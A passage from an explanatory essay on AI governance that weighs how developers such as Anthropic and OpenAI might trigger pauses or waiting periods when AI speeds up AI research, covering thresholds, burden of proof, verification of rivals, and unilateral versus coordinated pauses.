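Anthropic's policy also sets standards for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Anthropic can withhold information from them only when the law requires it or when it must do so to protect its legal rights. But a full review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the acceleration threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes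 that a model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to have that conclusion checked unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

Checking on a rival is harder, particularly one in another country. Anthropic's June essay points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. Verifying a rival's speedup would probably be harder than verifying that the rival had stopped, because inspectors would need scores for its unreleased models and an estimate of how fast it would progress without AI.

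### Acting earlier on weaker evidence

Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions. If the multiplier doubles every six months, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 would trigger the pause only about two and a half months earlier. A smaller speedup is also harder to detect. With the noisy scores from the earlier example, confirming a speedup that stayed at 1.5 would take 14 months instead of seven. An early threshold therefore has to use a different measure or require less proof.

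A high labor share could serve as an early warning that starts an investigation, with a pause only if the investigation confirmed a speedup. In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. If the company had been required to bring in outside investigators on June 1 because of that share, an eleven-week investigation would have ended in mid-August instead of late October. It might have found a smaller speedup, though, since Amodei dates the drastic acceleration to roughly that summer. A company could also use the warning to run trials in which some staff work without AI, before the speedup grows so large that such trials would delay too much work.

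Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Kinniment and colleagues warn that measurement is getting harder, which weakens a rule that requires proof of a doubling before a pause. If the developer had to show that it was below the threshold, it would have a reason to invest in better measurements. Anthropic adopted a version of this rule in October 2024, when its policy began to require an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold.

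A strict burden of proof can easily go too far. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. Under a strict burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to stop solely because its argument was weak, even though its models were probably safe. If nobody can measure a speedup well, every developer would have to stop indefinitely.

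It seems more reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on how disruptive the response is. A developer that can't show it is below the threshold could have to accept limited precautions, such as embedded evaluators or limits on using its newest model for research. A full halt would require positive evidence of a doubling.

### Commitments and proposals so far

OpenAI's 2025 framework already ties a halt to a measured speedup, whereas RAND's labor-share trigger would only lead governments to revisit their plans.

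Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead may seldom apply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also have difficulty getting the evidence it needs about competitors when they keep their speedups secret. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

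Amodei's September essay cites the speedup as a reason to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. By "pacing" he means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so, not that training should halt. His next steps after embedded evaluators are coordination among companies in democracies, which he says will need government support for legal reasons, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

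Anthropic followed with its own measures on November 30. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Parekh adds that safety and security researchers can use the model during the wait, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

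A big advantage of a waiting period is that nobody has to estimate a speedup, because it applies to every model that advances the frontier. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and immediately uses each one to help develop the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, a 60-day wait by at most 50%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model.

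Other proposals use capability levels. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a specified level. Amodei's proposals for legislation include capability thresholds that would block models unless safety and security had improved to match. Capability is easier to test than a speedup, but a capability threshold doesn't show how soon AI will reach the next level.

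A September appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. In Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, measure it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and leaves out the early steps. The objection also applies to speedup triggers, because a government can't enforce one until somebody can measure the speedup.

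### What if only one company stops?

A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic argues in its June essay that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who is in front. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

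How much ground a leader loses by pausing depends on how fast its rivals are moving. Suppose the leader has doubled its pace, its rivals have not, and the leader stops for six weeks. The rivals gain six weeks' worth of ordinary progress, which the leader can win back within six weeks of restarting. A short pause therefore sets the leader back fairly little if only the leader has sped up. If the rivals have also doubled their pace, they gain twelve weeks' worth, and the leader can't make it up without speeding up further. But then the rivals have crossed the threshold too, which strengthens the case for a trigger that applies to everyone.

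Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to slow China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up a small part of it, but a six-month pause could use up all of it.

Mowshowitz is less persuaded by Anthropic's argument that it can improve the industry by staying near the front and setting an example. He thinks this encourages competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate.

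A pause is worthwhile only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic says its much shorter delay has helped it move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
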